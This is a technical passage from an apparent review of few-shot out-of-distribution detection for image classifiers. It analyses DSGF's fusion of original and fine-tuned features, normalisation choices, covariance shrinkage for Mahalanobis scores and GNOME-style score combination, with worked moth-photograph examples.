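Joint training lets the layer use the two blocks for different distinctions. The original features might separate large hawk moths from small brown moths, while the fine-tuned features separate one brown species from another. But joint training can also leave one block nearly unused. This is more likely to happen to the original features, because fine-tuning and training the layer use the same images, and the fine-tuned features may separate those images much more cleanly than new ones. The layer would then rely on a distinction that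 partly disappears at test time. When one classifier learns from another's outputs, the usual remedy is to train the second on images not used to train the first. With two photographs per species, that would leave one for each stage.

The accuracy figures at two shots are consistent with this problem. When Dong and colleagues combined the original features with those of a fully fine-tuned copy, the new layer correctly labelled 55.3% of ID images on ImageNet-1k, 41.1% on Food-101 and 26.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 64.0%, 47.9% and 29.7% for linear probing. The new layer could have matched the linear probe by ignoring the fine-tuned features, but it did not learn to do so. The different training settings are another possible cause. Linear probing used a learning rate of 2.5 and batches of 512 images, while the new layer used a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.1 and batches of 32, so its weights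 for the original features may have needed more training.

Another limitation is that the layer uses the same weights for every input, so it cannot give the original features more influence when a photograph looks unlike any moth picture and less when it shows a plausible moth. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also adds a model with general knowledge, but adjusts that model's influence adaptively. Its Generalized Belief component guards against cases where the general model would cause detection errors.

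### What the training loss leaves out

All the training images are ID, and the loss depends only on how well the layer labels them. If two sets of weights label them equally well, the loss is the same for both, even if one is far better at detecting OOD inputs.

The white sheet behind the moths shows what this means for a single feature. Suppose one of the original features has the value $k$ whenever the sheet is visible and zero otherwise. In training it is always $k$, so its weight for class $c$ receives the gradient

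$$k\sum_i (p_{i,c} - y_{i,c}),$$

where $y_{i,c}$ is one if image $i$ belongs to class $c$ and zero otherwise. This is exactly $k$ times the gradient of the offset $b_c$. The weight acts as a second offset, and training has no reason to make it useful for detection. When a photograph of a car park arrives, the feature falls to zero and each logit loses whatever the weight was contributing. The familiarity score may go down or up. Preserving a feature that detects the car park does not ensure that the logits make good use of it.

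The logits don't contain all the information in the features. If each model outputs 768 features, the concatenated vector has 1,536 numbers. A layer for 100 species reduces these to 100 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,436 independent directions without changing any logit. No logit score can detect an unfamiliar input that differs from the training images only in those directions. The nearest-neighbour score can still detect it because it uses the whole vector, although a difference in a few directions may be small compared with the ordinary variation in the rest.

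Adding two sets of logits can still help with detection as a side effect. Write $a_c$ and $b'_c$ for the contributions of the original and fine-tuned features to the logit of class $c$, with the offset left out. Then

$$\max_c\,(a_c + b'_c) \le \max_c a_c + \max_c b'_c,$$

and the two sides are equal only if both contributions are highest for the same class. Take three species and two photographs:

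| Photograph | Original features | Fine-tuned features | Sum | Maximum logit | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar moth | 4, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 1 | 7, 1, 1 | 7 | 99.5% |
| Unknown moth | 4, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 4, 2, 3 | 4 | 66.5% |

Each model's highest contribution is the same for both photographs, so the maximum logit from either model alone can't separate them. The maximum of the summed logits can, because the two models' highest contributions are for different species on the unknown moth. An OOD input has no correct label, so this mismatch should be more common than on familiar moths. But joint training doesn't require the highest contributions to match. If each block has learned only part of the classification task, they may also differ on familiar species, which would lower the scores of ID photographs.

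### Parameters and training settings

At that size, the new layer for ImageNet-1k has $1{,}000 \times 1{,}536$ weights and 1,000 offsets, or 1,537,000 parameters. Two-shot training fits them to 2,000 images, about 769 parameters per image.

The number of features per image is a better guide than that ratio to what a linear layer can memorise. With 1,536 features, the layer can fit any labelling of up to 1,537 images, even random labels, unless some of the feature vectors are redundant. Two-shot Food-101 has 202 images, so perfect training accuracy would not be evidence that the layer had learned anything about food. The same is true of a linear probe on 768 features, so concatenation did not create this problem. Two-shot ImageNet-1k has 2,000 images, which is above the limit, so the layer can fit every label only if the features already group the classes to some extent.

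Full fine-tuning is riskier because the first stage uses the same 2,000 images to adjust all of the model's weights, about 86 million in the common Base size of vision transformer. The second stage can reduce the influence of the resulting features but cannot repair them.

Few-shot training also leaves much of the new layer untouched. Each gradient is a multiple of a training image's feature vector, so 202 images can change a class's weights in at most 202 of the 1,536 directions. In the other 1,334 or more, the weights keep their initial values, which are usually random. An OOD input that varies in those directions therefore adds noise to its own logits. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, is the one part of training that can reduce this noise. At two shots, Dong and colleagues used these settings for the new layer:

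| How the copy was fine-tuned | Setting | ImageNet-1k | Food-101 | Oxford-PETS | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapters | Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Weight decay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt tokens | Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Weight decay | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

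Seven of the twelve cases used no weight decay. In plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, weight decay shrinks an otherwise unchanged weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. For a copy fully fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, the total shrinkage is about 0.1% over all 20 epochs, which is negligible. For prompt tokens trained on CIFAR-100, it is about three quarters, enough to remove most of the initial noise.

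The learning rates also changed with the number of shots. For a fully fine-tuned copy on ImageNet-1k, the learning rate of the new layer was 0.01 at two and four shots, 0.1 at eight and sixteen, and 0.001 on the full training set. In the first stage, full fine-tuning on Food-101 and CIFAR-100 used a learning rate of 0.001 at two and four shots and 0.0001 from eight shots up. Larger steps move the features further from their starting point, which may partly explain why full fine-tuning did damage at low shot counts.

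Dong and colleagues report the best settings for each ID dataset and note that these usually do not carry over to other datasets. To find settings for a new set of moths, or to pick the best checkpoint in the first step, a user normally needs labelled images that are not in the training set. If the user sets aside five per species for this, the two-shot detector needs seven labelled photographs per species in total.

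### The cost of a second model

With a fully fine-tuned copy, DSGF has to store two complete networks. For the Base size, each takes about 344 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Every image also has to pass through both networks, which doubles the computation. One pass takes roughly 17.5 billion multiplications for a 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches, while the new layer adds only 1.5 million, even with a thousand classes. The two passes are independent, so with enough hardware they can run at the same time, and the delay need not double. Dong and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor.

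The nearest-neighbour score also needs a stored vector for every training image, and concatenation doubles the length of each vector. The extra storage hardly matters in the few-shot setting, since the 2,000 vectors for two-shot ImageNet-1k take about 12 megabytes. Vectors for the full training set of 1.28 million images would take nearly 8 gigabytes.

Fine-tuning with adapters or prompt tokens avoids most of the extra storage. The original weights stay frozen, so the two models can share them, and switching off the added parts recovers the original model exactly. Ten prompt tokens in each of 12 layers add 92,160 parameters, about 0.1% of the network. For ImageNet-1k, the new classification layer is about 17 times larger than the prompts.

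However, sharing the weights saves little computation. Prompt tokens change the activations within the first transformer layer, and adapters change them before the second. The two models then compute different activations even where they share weights, so each photograph still needs nearly two full passes.

Placing adapters only in the later layers would reduce computation. If only the last three of the 12 layers had adapters, the pre-trained and fine-tuned models could share the first nine, and a photograph would pass through 15 layers in total instead of 24. But the fine-tuned features would probably stay closer to the pre-trained ones and add less information to them.

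### Publication history and the claim to be first

Dong and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in November 2023. In 2024, *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* published *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection With Pre-Trained Model Features* (Dong, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Four of its six authors also worked on the preprint, and its title describes the central idea of DSGF, so it is probably the journal version, but its method and results may differ. The training settings and accuracy figures above come from the preprint.

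LoCoOp addressed few-shot OOD detection earlier in 2023, so the preprint goes too far in presenting it as a new task. Dong and colleagues' benchmark is a more distinctive contribution because it tests all four kinds of tuning with the same scores and shot counts.

Earlier in 2023, Chen and colleagues had already used a pre-trained and a fine-tuned model together for text with GNOME, but they added scores and used thousands of labelled examples. DSGF's contribution is therefore to apply feature-level fusion to images and test it with as few as two labelled examples per class.

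## Does it matter how the two sets of features are normalised and joined?

It can matter a great deal in principle, because two ways of joining the same features can put the same pair of photographs in opposite orders. Dong and colleagues nevertheless report identical performance for three ways of applying the nearest-neighbour score to the original and fine-tuned features:

- Joint normalisation concatenates the two vectors and then scales the result to length one.
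- Separate normalisation scales each vector to length one and then concatenates them.
- Separate scores takes the nearest-neighbour score from each model and adds the two.

All three discard the overall length of the features, which can otherwise make distances misleading. When Sun and colleagues used distances between feature vectors on ImageNet-1k, normalising the vectors cut FPR@95 from about 99% to 38%. In their model, ID images tended to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two familiar moths with vectors of length 10 and a cosine of 0.8 would be 6.3 apart. An unknown moth with a vector of length 4 would be only 4.0 from a training vector of the same length, even if their cosine were just 0.5.

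### The similarity that each method computes

Let $r$ and $s$ be the lengths of a new image's original and fine-tuned feature vectors, and $r_i$ and $s_i$ the same lengths for training image $i$. Let $u_i$ be the cosine between the two images' original features, and $v_i$ the cosine between their fine-tuned features. Joint normalisation then gives

$$S_{\text{joint}} = \max_i \frac{r r_i u_i + s s_i v_i}{\sqrt{r^2+s^2}\,\sqrt{r_i^2+s_i^2}}.$$

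If $r$ and $s$ are the same for every image, this is a weighted average of the two cosines, with weights proportional to $r^2$ and $s^2$. The lengths are squared because the new image and the training image each contribute one factor.

With separate normalisation, each block has length one and the joined vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the similarity is the plain average:

$$S_{\text{sep}} = \max_i \frac{u_i+v_i}{2}.$$

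Separate scores lets each model choose its own nearest training image. Halving the sum puts it on the same scale:

$$S_{\text{scores}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_i u_i + \max_i v_i\right) \ge S_{\text{sep}}.$$

The two are equal only if some training image is the nearest in both feature spaces.

Joint and separate normalisation give the same similarities if the two blocks have equal lengths in every image. If the ratio of the lengths varies, joint normalisation also lowers the similarity between images with different ratios. Suppose a training image has block lengths of 10 and 10, and a new image has blocks that point in the same directions but have lengths of 10 and 5. The cosine similarity is 1 within each block, but the joint similarity is 0.95. This could help detection if unfamiliar inputs shorten only one block, but it would add noise if the ratio also varies among familiar images.

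### A pair of photographs in opposite orders

Suppose image X has a cosine of 0.9 with training image A in the original features and 0.4 in the fine-tuned features. Its cosines with training image B are 0.5 and 0.8, in the same order. Image Y has a cosine of 0.8 with one training image in both sets of features, and lower cosines with all the others. For joint normalisation, suppose the original vectors all have length 10 and the fine-tuned vectors all have length 2, so the original cosine has a weight of 100 and the fine-tuned cosine a weight of 4.

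| Image | Separate normalisation | Separate scores (halved) | Joint normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Under separate normalisation, A and B both have an average cosine of 0.65 to X. A's cosines are 0.9 on the pre-trained features and 0.4 on the fine-tuned features, while B's are 0.5 and 0.8. Scoring each feature set separately combines the 0.9 from A with the 0.8 from B. Joint normalisation gives the pre-trained features a weight of 100 and the fine-tuned features a weight of 4, so A alone gives X a score of $(100\times0.9+4\times0.4)/104=0.88$. If X is OOD and Y is ID, only separate normalisation ranks them correctly.

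If A and B are different species, X has the general appearance of one and the wing markings of the other, which is a good reason to give it a low score. If they are the same species, X may be an ordinary specimen with the same pose as A and the same markings as B, and separate normalisation would then give a familiar moth too low a score. This error is more likely with only two photographs per species, since neither may match a new specimen in both pose and markings.

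A compromise would be to let the models choose different photographs but only of the same species:

$$\max_c\left(\max_{i \in c} u_i + \max_{i \in c} v_i\right).$$

Dong and colleagues' three methods do not include this one.

### Why the measured results might still match

Real features may have more similar lengths than in this example. A vision transformer normally ends with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector so that its features have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then multiplies each feature by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. If every gain were one and every offset zero, all vectors of 768 features would have a length of $\sqrt{768}$, or 27.7, and joint and separate normalisation would be the same. Adapters and prompt tokens leave the original gains frozen, and full fine-tuning with a small learning rate may not change them much. But the gains differ between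 features in real models, so lengths can still vary from image to image.

The nearest training image may also often be the same in both feature spaces, particularly after light fine-tuning. Two methods can give different scores but the same AUROC if they rank the images in the same order. On Food-101, most methods are already above 99%, which leaves little room for a difference.

All this makes similar results likely, but not identical ones. Separate scores and separate normalisation would match exactly if the code added the two cosines for each training image before taking the maximum, because that calculation is the same as separate normalisation. Dong and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter for other models. Separate normalisation seems the safest default, because the weights of the two models then don't depend on arbitrary feature lengths.

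### Choosing the weights deliberately

Equal weights are not necessarily best. Multiplying the normalised original block by $\sqrt{w}$ and the fine-tuned block by $\sqrt{1-w}$ gives a similarity of $w u_i+(1-w)v_i$, where $w$ ranges from 0 (fine-tuned features only) to 1 (original features only). No published few-shot test appears to vary $w$, but Dong and colleagues' results suggest that it matters. With ImageNet-1k as the ID data and scenes from the SUN collection as OOD inputs, the two-shot nearest-neighbour AUROC was 81.3% for the original features, 71.1% for the fully fine-tuned ones and 77.3% for the two combined, so setting $w=1$ would have been better than combining them as they did. At 16 shots, the fine-tuned features did better than the original ones (84.6% against 82.7%), and the combination reached 83.6%. The best weight probably shifts towards the fine-tuned features as the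 number of shots grows.

It also depends on the type of shift. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues that any fixed weighting, including concatenation, will underperform on at least one type. The experiments used three frozen pre-trained networks and the full CIFAR-10 training set, so they involved neither few-shot data nor a fine-tuned copy. For each set of features, a diffusion model estimated how probable an input was, and low probability meant OOD. The table gives AUROC:

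| Features | House numbers | New classes (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.7% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 96.4% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 98.1% |
| All three concatenated | 92.7% | 89.5% | 97.3% |

The concatenated features never gave the best result, which supports Bhuyan's argument. But their worst result was 89.5%, while each single network fell below 85% on at least one test, so a fixed combination can be a good choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect. The combination needed a large diffusion model, since one with half the hidden width reached only 61.7% on the new classes.

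Feature lengths also affect the classification layer that DSGF trains on the concatenated features, because its procedure has no normalisation step before this layer. For one training image, a step of gradient descent changes the original block's contribution to the logits in proportion to $r^2$, and the fine-tuned block's contribution in proportion to $s^2$. With lengths of 10 and 2, the original block's contribution changes 25 times as much per step. Larger weights on the fine-tuned features could eventually compensate, but 20 epochs may be too few. Normalising each block first would avoid this imbalance, though the layer would then need a different learning rate.

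### Mahalanobis distance on the joined features

The Mahalanobis score measures distance to class means instead of individual images, but joining features or adding scores leads to a similar difference. Suppose that the original and fine-tuned features are uncorrelated around their class means. The covariance matrix then has two separate blocks, and so does its inverse, so the squared distance to class $c$ is a sum:

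$$D_c(x) = D_{o,c}(x) + D_{ft,c}(x).$$

The detector takes the smallest of these sums, $\min_c (D_{o,c}+D_{ft,c})$. Adding the scores from two separate detectors instead gives $\min_c D_{o,c} + \min_c D_{ft,c}$, which is never larger and can combine distances to two different species. Suppose an unknown moth's distance to species 1 is 2 in the original features and 9 in the fine-tuned features, and its distance to species 2 is 9 in the original features and 2 in the fine-tuned features. It scores 11 with the joined features and 4 with the separate detectors. A familiar moth at a distance of 3 from its own species in both sets of features scores 6 either way, so only the joined features rank the unknown moth as less familiar.

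The two sets of features are likely to be strongly correlated, because they come from the same photograph and from networks that started out identical. Suppose one feature from each model has a variance of one, and the correlation between them is 0.9. With a full covariance matrix, the squared distance is $2/(1+0.9)$, or about 1.05, if both features deviate from the class mean by +1, and $2/(1-0.9)$, or 20, if one deviates by +1 and the other by −1. Separate distances add up to 2 in both cases, so they miss this unusual disagreement between the two models. This is a strong theoretical argument for joining features rather than scores, but it depends on a good estimate of the correlations, which is hard to get from a few photographs. Chen and colleagues also got poor results when they concatenated text features.

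### Too few examples for the covariance

With $N$ classes and $M$ shots, the covariance matrix has a rank of at most $N(M-1)$. Each class provides $M$ deviations from its own mean, but they add up to zero, so at most $M-1$ of them are independent. To be invertible, the matrix for two joined sets of 768 features needs a rank of 1,536. The table shows the largest possible number of independent deviations:

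| ID data | Classes | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-PETS | 37 | 37 | 111 | 259 | 555 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 101 | 303 | 707 | 1,515 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 15,000 |

Only ImageNet-1k with at least four shots has enough. Concatenation makes the problem worse because a single model needs only 768, which ImageNet-1k reaches at two shots and CIFAR-100 and Food-101 reach at 16.

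For the 37 pet breeds at two shots, a pseudo-inverse of the covariance uses only 37 of the 1,536 directions. If a new image deviates equally in all directions, 97.6% of its squared deviation has no effect on the score. The training images also provide no useful reference. If the 37 deviations are independent and the covariance is an average over the 74 images, every training image has a squared distance of exactly 37 from its class mean, however typical or odd it looks.

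In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested how much a poor covariance estimate harms detection. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples of each kind of request in ROSTD and tried to detect requests of other kinds. When they estimated the covariance matrix from the same 60 training examples, AUROC was 85.0%. When they kept the five-shot model but estimated the matrix from about 30,000 examples, AUROC rose to 98.9%, close to the 99.8% of a model trained on the full dataset. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples. The five-shot features were already good enough, and the covariance estimate was the main problem.

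Talur and colleagues measure deviations from the overall mean rather than from class means, so the calculation needs no labels. Unlabelled photographs from the same light traps could therefore give a better covariance estimate for moths. But some of those photographs might show unknown species, which would make those species look more familiar.

### Shrinkage and dimension reduction

Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible by mixing it with a simple one:

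$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance of a feature. Every direction now has some variance, even those in which the training examples didn't vary. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses $\alpha$ to minimise the expected squared error of the estimate. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) applies this method to image features and warns that the ordinary estimate is unstable unless there are many more examples than features.

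A simpler method keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which contains the variance of each feature, and sets all correlations to zero. Talur and colleagues compared both methods with the ordinary covariance and the energy score. The table gives AUROC at five shots, averaged over 20 training samples:

| ID data | Labelled examples | Ordinary | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
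| ROSTD, three broad classes | 15 | 71.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.4% |
| SNIPS, five classes | 25 | 76.6% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 95.0% |

Both corrections helped a lot with few examples and barely at all with 750. At ten shots on CLINC150, the ordinary covariance and shrinkage both scored 96.1%. The advantage of shrinkage over energy is less convincing because it is at most 1.5 points, while results on ROSTD and SNIPS typically varied by about three points or more between training samples. On ROSTD, shrinkage closed only about two thirds of the gap between the ordinary estimate and the one from 30,000 examples.

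The diagonal method did almost as well as shrinkage for these single models. For joined features, though, it discards the correlations between the two models, so it cannot detect when they disagree in an unusual way.

Shrinkage also makes feature lengths matter. Without it, an invertible covariance matrix cancels any constant rescaling of a block. But suppose the original features have a variance of 1 and the fine-tuned ones, being five times shorter, a variance of 0.04. The average is 0.52, so shrinkage with $\alpha=0.1$ multiplies each variance by 0.9 and adds 0.052. The variance of the original features falls slightly, to 0.952, while that of the fine-tuned features more than doubles, to 0.088. Deviations in the fine-tuned features then count for less than half as much as before. Scaling both blocks to a similar variance first would avoid this.

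*Calibrating Higher-Order Statistics for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (2024) also uses this kind of rescaling, but after shrinkage. It converts the shrunk covariance into a correlation matrix, in which every feature has a variance of one. The method is meant to classify images from new classes with five examples each, and it has to correct for differences between those classes and the ones used to train the network.

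*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) scales features to length one and adds 0.00001 to each variance. This is a sensible way to stabilise a matrix estimated from a large training set. But for the pets at two shots, it would give each of the 1,499 unobserved directions a weight of 100,000, whereas a pseudo-inverse gives them zero. The score would then depend almost entirely on these directions instead of ignoring them, even though the training data contain no information about how familiar images vary there.

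Dimension reduction avoids the unobserved directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training features vary most, and the detector computes the Mahalanobis distance in those alone. On raw concatenated features, the longer block would dominate the choice of directions, so this method also needs separate normalisation. A more serious risk is that the discarded directions are the useful ones. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the score with different subsets of directions. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions, but a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k did best mainly with the low-variance ones. With a similar model and two shots, keeping only the largest components could lose much of the signal.

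### Feature lengths and the normal distribution

Even with plenty of data, varying feature lengths can spoil the Mahalanobis score. The score assumes that each class is normally distributed, which in high dimensions implies that lengths within a class hardly vary. If 1,024 independent features each have a mean of zero and a variance of one, nearly all vectors have lengths between 30 and 34, because the random variations in so many features average out.

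In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that feature vectors vary much more in length in many real models, both within and between classes. A covariance matrix shared by all classes is then too narrow for some and too wide for others. In a SwinV2 model, images with short feature vectors tended to get more ID-like scores than images with long ones, whether they were ID or OOD. Artificially lengthening the vectors of OOD images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. This also explains some failures on plain black or other single-colour images, which produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

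Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length one before estimating the class means and the covariance, and does the same to each new image. For SwinV2, this reduced a measure of how far each class's variance differs from the shared variance from 0.26 to 0.12. Its FPR@95 on NINCO, a collection of new classes checked for accidental ID images, fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models, average FPR@95 fell from 53.8% to 42.9% on NINCO and from 42.5% to 34.9% over five OOD collections. The five-collection average improved for 41 of the 44 models.

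Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with a recipe called augreg, which combines data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already varied about as little as a normal distribution predicts. For the Base-size model, normalisation raised FPR@95 from 25.7% to 28.3%. For a model with the same architecture and pre-training data but the original training recipe, it lowered FPR@95 from 30.9% to 27.5%. Architecture and pre-training data are therefore not enough to predict whether normalisation will help.

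These tests used single models and the full ImageNet training set. For joined features, the same reasoning favours normalising each block separately, because scaling only the concatenated vector to length one still lets the length of each block vary between images. For example, if the original block has length 10, a fine-tuned block of length 2 is scaled to 0.20, and one of length 5 is scaled to 0.45.

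Features can also be partly normalised. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$, so $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged and $\beta=1$ scales them to length one. Over 12 models and five OOD collections, average FPR@95 was 37.2% with $\beta=0$, 36.0% with $\beta=1$ and 35.3% with $\beta$ chosen for each model from ID data. The best value varied widely between models and OOD collections, and was sometimes negative.

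For two joined blocks, $\beta$ would also change their relative weight in the nearest-neighbour score. If the blocks have lengths of 10 and 2, their weights are 100 to 4 at $\beta=0$, 10 to 2 at $\beta=0.5$ and 1 to 1 at $\beta=1$. Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ from the 50 nearest neighbours of each image and from the way variance is spread within classes. Two photographs per species are too few to estimate either reliably, and the average gain over full normalisation is only 0.7 points.

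## When is it better to combine scores, or to use the two models in turn?

Averaging the two models' scores is a good choice when the kind of OOD input is not known in advance. Using the models in turn works well when the original model can easily recognise foreign inputs. If only one kind of shift is likely, one kind of model can be enough. All the evidence for this comes from large training sets.

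### Putting two distances on one scale

GNOME, the method of Chen and colleagues, combines Mahalanobis distances in three steps:

1. Compute the distance from the input to the nearest class mean in the original features, $D_o(x)$, and in the fine-tuned features, $D_{ft}(x)$.
2. Standardise each distance. Subtract the mean $m$ of that model's distances on ID validation data, and divide by their standard deviation $\sigma$.
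3. Average the two results and reverse the sign, so that a higher score means a more familiar input.

$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D_o(x)-m_o}{\sigma_o}+\frac{D_{ft}(x)-m_{ft}}{\sigma_{ft}}\right)$$

Suppose familiar moths have an average distance of 100 in the original features, with a standard deviation of 20, and an average of 10 in the fine-tuned features, with a standard deviation of 2. The table leaves out the final change of sign, so higher numbers mean less familiar:

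| Image | Original distance | Fine-tuned distance | Standardised | Average, standardised | Average, unstandardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical familiar moth | 100 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 55 |
| X | 180 | 10 | 4 and 0 | 2 | 95 |
| Y | 100 | 18 | 0 and 4 | 2 | 59 |

X and Y are equally unusual, each by four standard deviations in one model. But if the distances aren't standardised, Y is hard to tell from a familiar moth. If the two distances vary independently among familiar moths, their unstandardised average has a standard deviation of about 10, so Y's average of 59 is well within the normal range.

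Chen and colleagues attribute the mismatch in scale to the varying lengths of the feature vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because an invertible covariance matrix cancels any constant rescaling of the features. It also makes the average squared distance from training examples to their own class means equal to the number of features, which is 768 for both models. The two models can still differ in the spread of these distances and in the distances of OOD texts.

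Standardising matches the means and standard deviations of the scores but not their tails. A score four standard deviations from the mean might occur for one in a hundred familiar moths in one model and one in ten thousand in the other. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) instead uses p-values to combine scores from different layers of one network. A p-value here is the share of ID validation inputs that look at least as unusual as the new one, so it has the same meaning for every score. But p-values don't distinguish between inputs whose scores are beyond the range of the validation data. With 99 validation photographs, the usual formula gives a p-value of 0.01 to every image that is further away than all of them, however much further.

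### What GNOME gains

Chen and colleagues tested GNOME on the same eight pairs of text collections that showed the reversal between original and fine-tuned features. They also compared it with ordinary ensembles, which add up the scores of several models fine-tuned from different random seeds. All the detectors in this table use Mahalanobis distance, and the figures are FPR@95:

| Detector | Non-semantic shift | New classes | Average |
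|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.9% | 70.7% | 50.3% |
| Fine-tuned model | 81.0% | 33.9% | 57.4% |
| Two fine-tuned models | 81.4% | 30.8% | 56.1% |
| Five fine-tuned models | 80.6% | 30.1% | 55.4% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% | 36.5% |

GNOME has the best average by a wide margin, but it beat both of its component models on only one of the eight pairs, AGNews, and by less than a point. Someone who knew the type of shift in advance and chose the better model each time would have averaged 31.9%. GNOME is seven points worse than the better model on non-semantic shift and two points worse on new classes. On these pairs, it is mainly useful when the type of shift is unknown, because it avoids the much larger drop in performance from choosing the wrong model.

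The ensembles barely helped with non-semantic shift, because fine-tuning had damaged all of their members in much the same way. But on new classes, two fine-tuned models did five points better than GNOME with the same number of forward passes. A second fine-tuned copy is therefore a better use of the extra computation if new classes are the only concern.

When both kinds of shift occurred together, however, the combination was clearly better than either model alone. With short film reviews (SST-2) as the ID data and texts from unrelated tasks as OOD inputs, GNOME reached an FPR@95 of 26.0%, compared with 35.8% for the original model and 48.8% for the fine-tuned one. This is probably because many texts were moderately unusual in both sets of features.

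The gain also depends on how well the original model is used. Using token averages from the first and last layers lowered the original model's average FPR@95 from 50.3% to 41.8%. GNOME's fell only from 36.5% to 35.9%, so its lead over the original model shrank from 14 points to 6. GNOME also outperformed both of its component models when other language models were used, with an FPR@95 of 51.0% for BERT and 44.9% for RoBERTa-large.

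### Why the scores should come from different features

Averaging several scores often helps, even when they all come from one network. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), which averages scores from different layers, gives conditions under which this improves detection. One is that the scores are not perfectly correlated. If two standardised scores have correlation $\rho$ on ID inputs, their average has variance $(1+\rho)/2$, so averaging halves the variance when $\rho=0$ and leaves it unchanged when $\rho=1$. Another is that the scores vary more across layers for OOD inputs than for ID ones.

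Some of GNOME's gain could therefore come from combining scores in general. For example, *TriScore* (2026) combines three scores from a single network, but combining three existing scores by rank did better than its own method on two of the four networks tested. A fair test of GNOME would include a combination of two different scores from the fine-tuned model alone, which Chen and colleagues did not try. This combination would probably do badly on non-semantic shift, because each score they took from the ordinary fine-tuned model alone had an average FPR@95 of about 75% or more there.

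*CORE* (2026) makes the same point about earlier methods that combine a Mahalanobis distance with a nearest-neighbour distance, or energy with a nearest-neighbour similarity. Both parts of each combination use the same features, so both get worse when those features are poor. The original and fine-tuned models at least have different weaknesses.

Adding is not the only way to combine the two models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the likelihood ratio between a pre-trained language model and its fine-tuned version. In logarithms, this is a difference:

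$$S_{\text{LR}}(x)=\log p_{ft}(x)-\log p_o(x).$$

Suppose someone fine-tunes a language model on questions about moths. A common greeting might have a log-probability of −10 under both the original and fine-tuned models, while a technical question about moths might have −40 under the original and −25 under the fine-tuned one. Ranking by the fine-tuned model's score alone would make the greeting seem more familiar than the moth question. The original model's score measures how predictable the text is in general, rather than how close it is to the ID data. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's score gives 0 for the greeting and 15 for the moth question, which ranks them correctly. Zhang and colleagues use this method to detect OOD questions in question-answering systems. It requires models that assign a probability to the whole input, which an ordinary image classifier does not do.

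### Standardised or not, mean or maximum

Chen and colleagues also tested GNOME without standardising, and with the larger of the two distances instead of their average. The "mixed" column covers the tests in which both kinds of shift occur together, and all figures are FPR@95:

| Standardised? | Combination | Non-semantic shift | New classes | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mean | 36.9% | 36.1% | 13.0% |
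| Yes | Maximum | 38.3% | 37.9% | 14.0% |
| No | Mean | 44.0% | 33.3% | 20.5% |
| No | Maximum | 45.3% | 33.9% | 24.8% |

Leaving out the standardisation made results worse on non-semantic shift and slightly better on new classes. This suggests that the fine-tuned distances had more influence on the unstandardised average, whereas the original distances have more influence in the moth example. Rescaling each distance by its minimum and maximum also did worse than standardising, perhaps because a single extreme text can determine the scale.

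The mean was better than the maximum throughout, but by less than two points when the distances were standardised. The mean is better suited to inputs that are unusual in both models, and the maximum to inputs that are unusual in only one. For example, if the standardised distances follow independent normal distributions on ID data and the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, the mean flags an input when its average distance exceeds 1.16 standard deviations, and the maximum when either distance exceeds 1.95. An input with a distance of zero in one model must then reach 2.33 in the other for the mean to flag it, while an input that is equally unusual in both needs only 1.16 in each.

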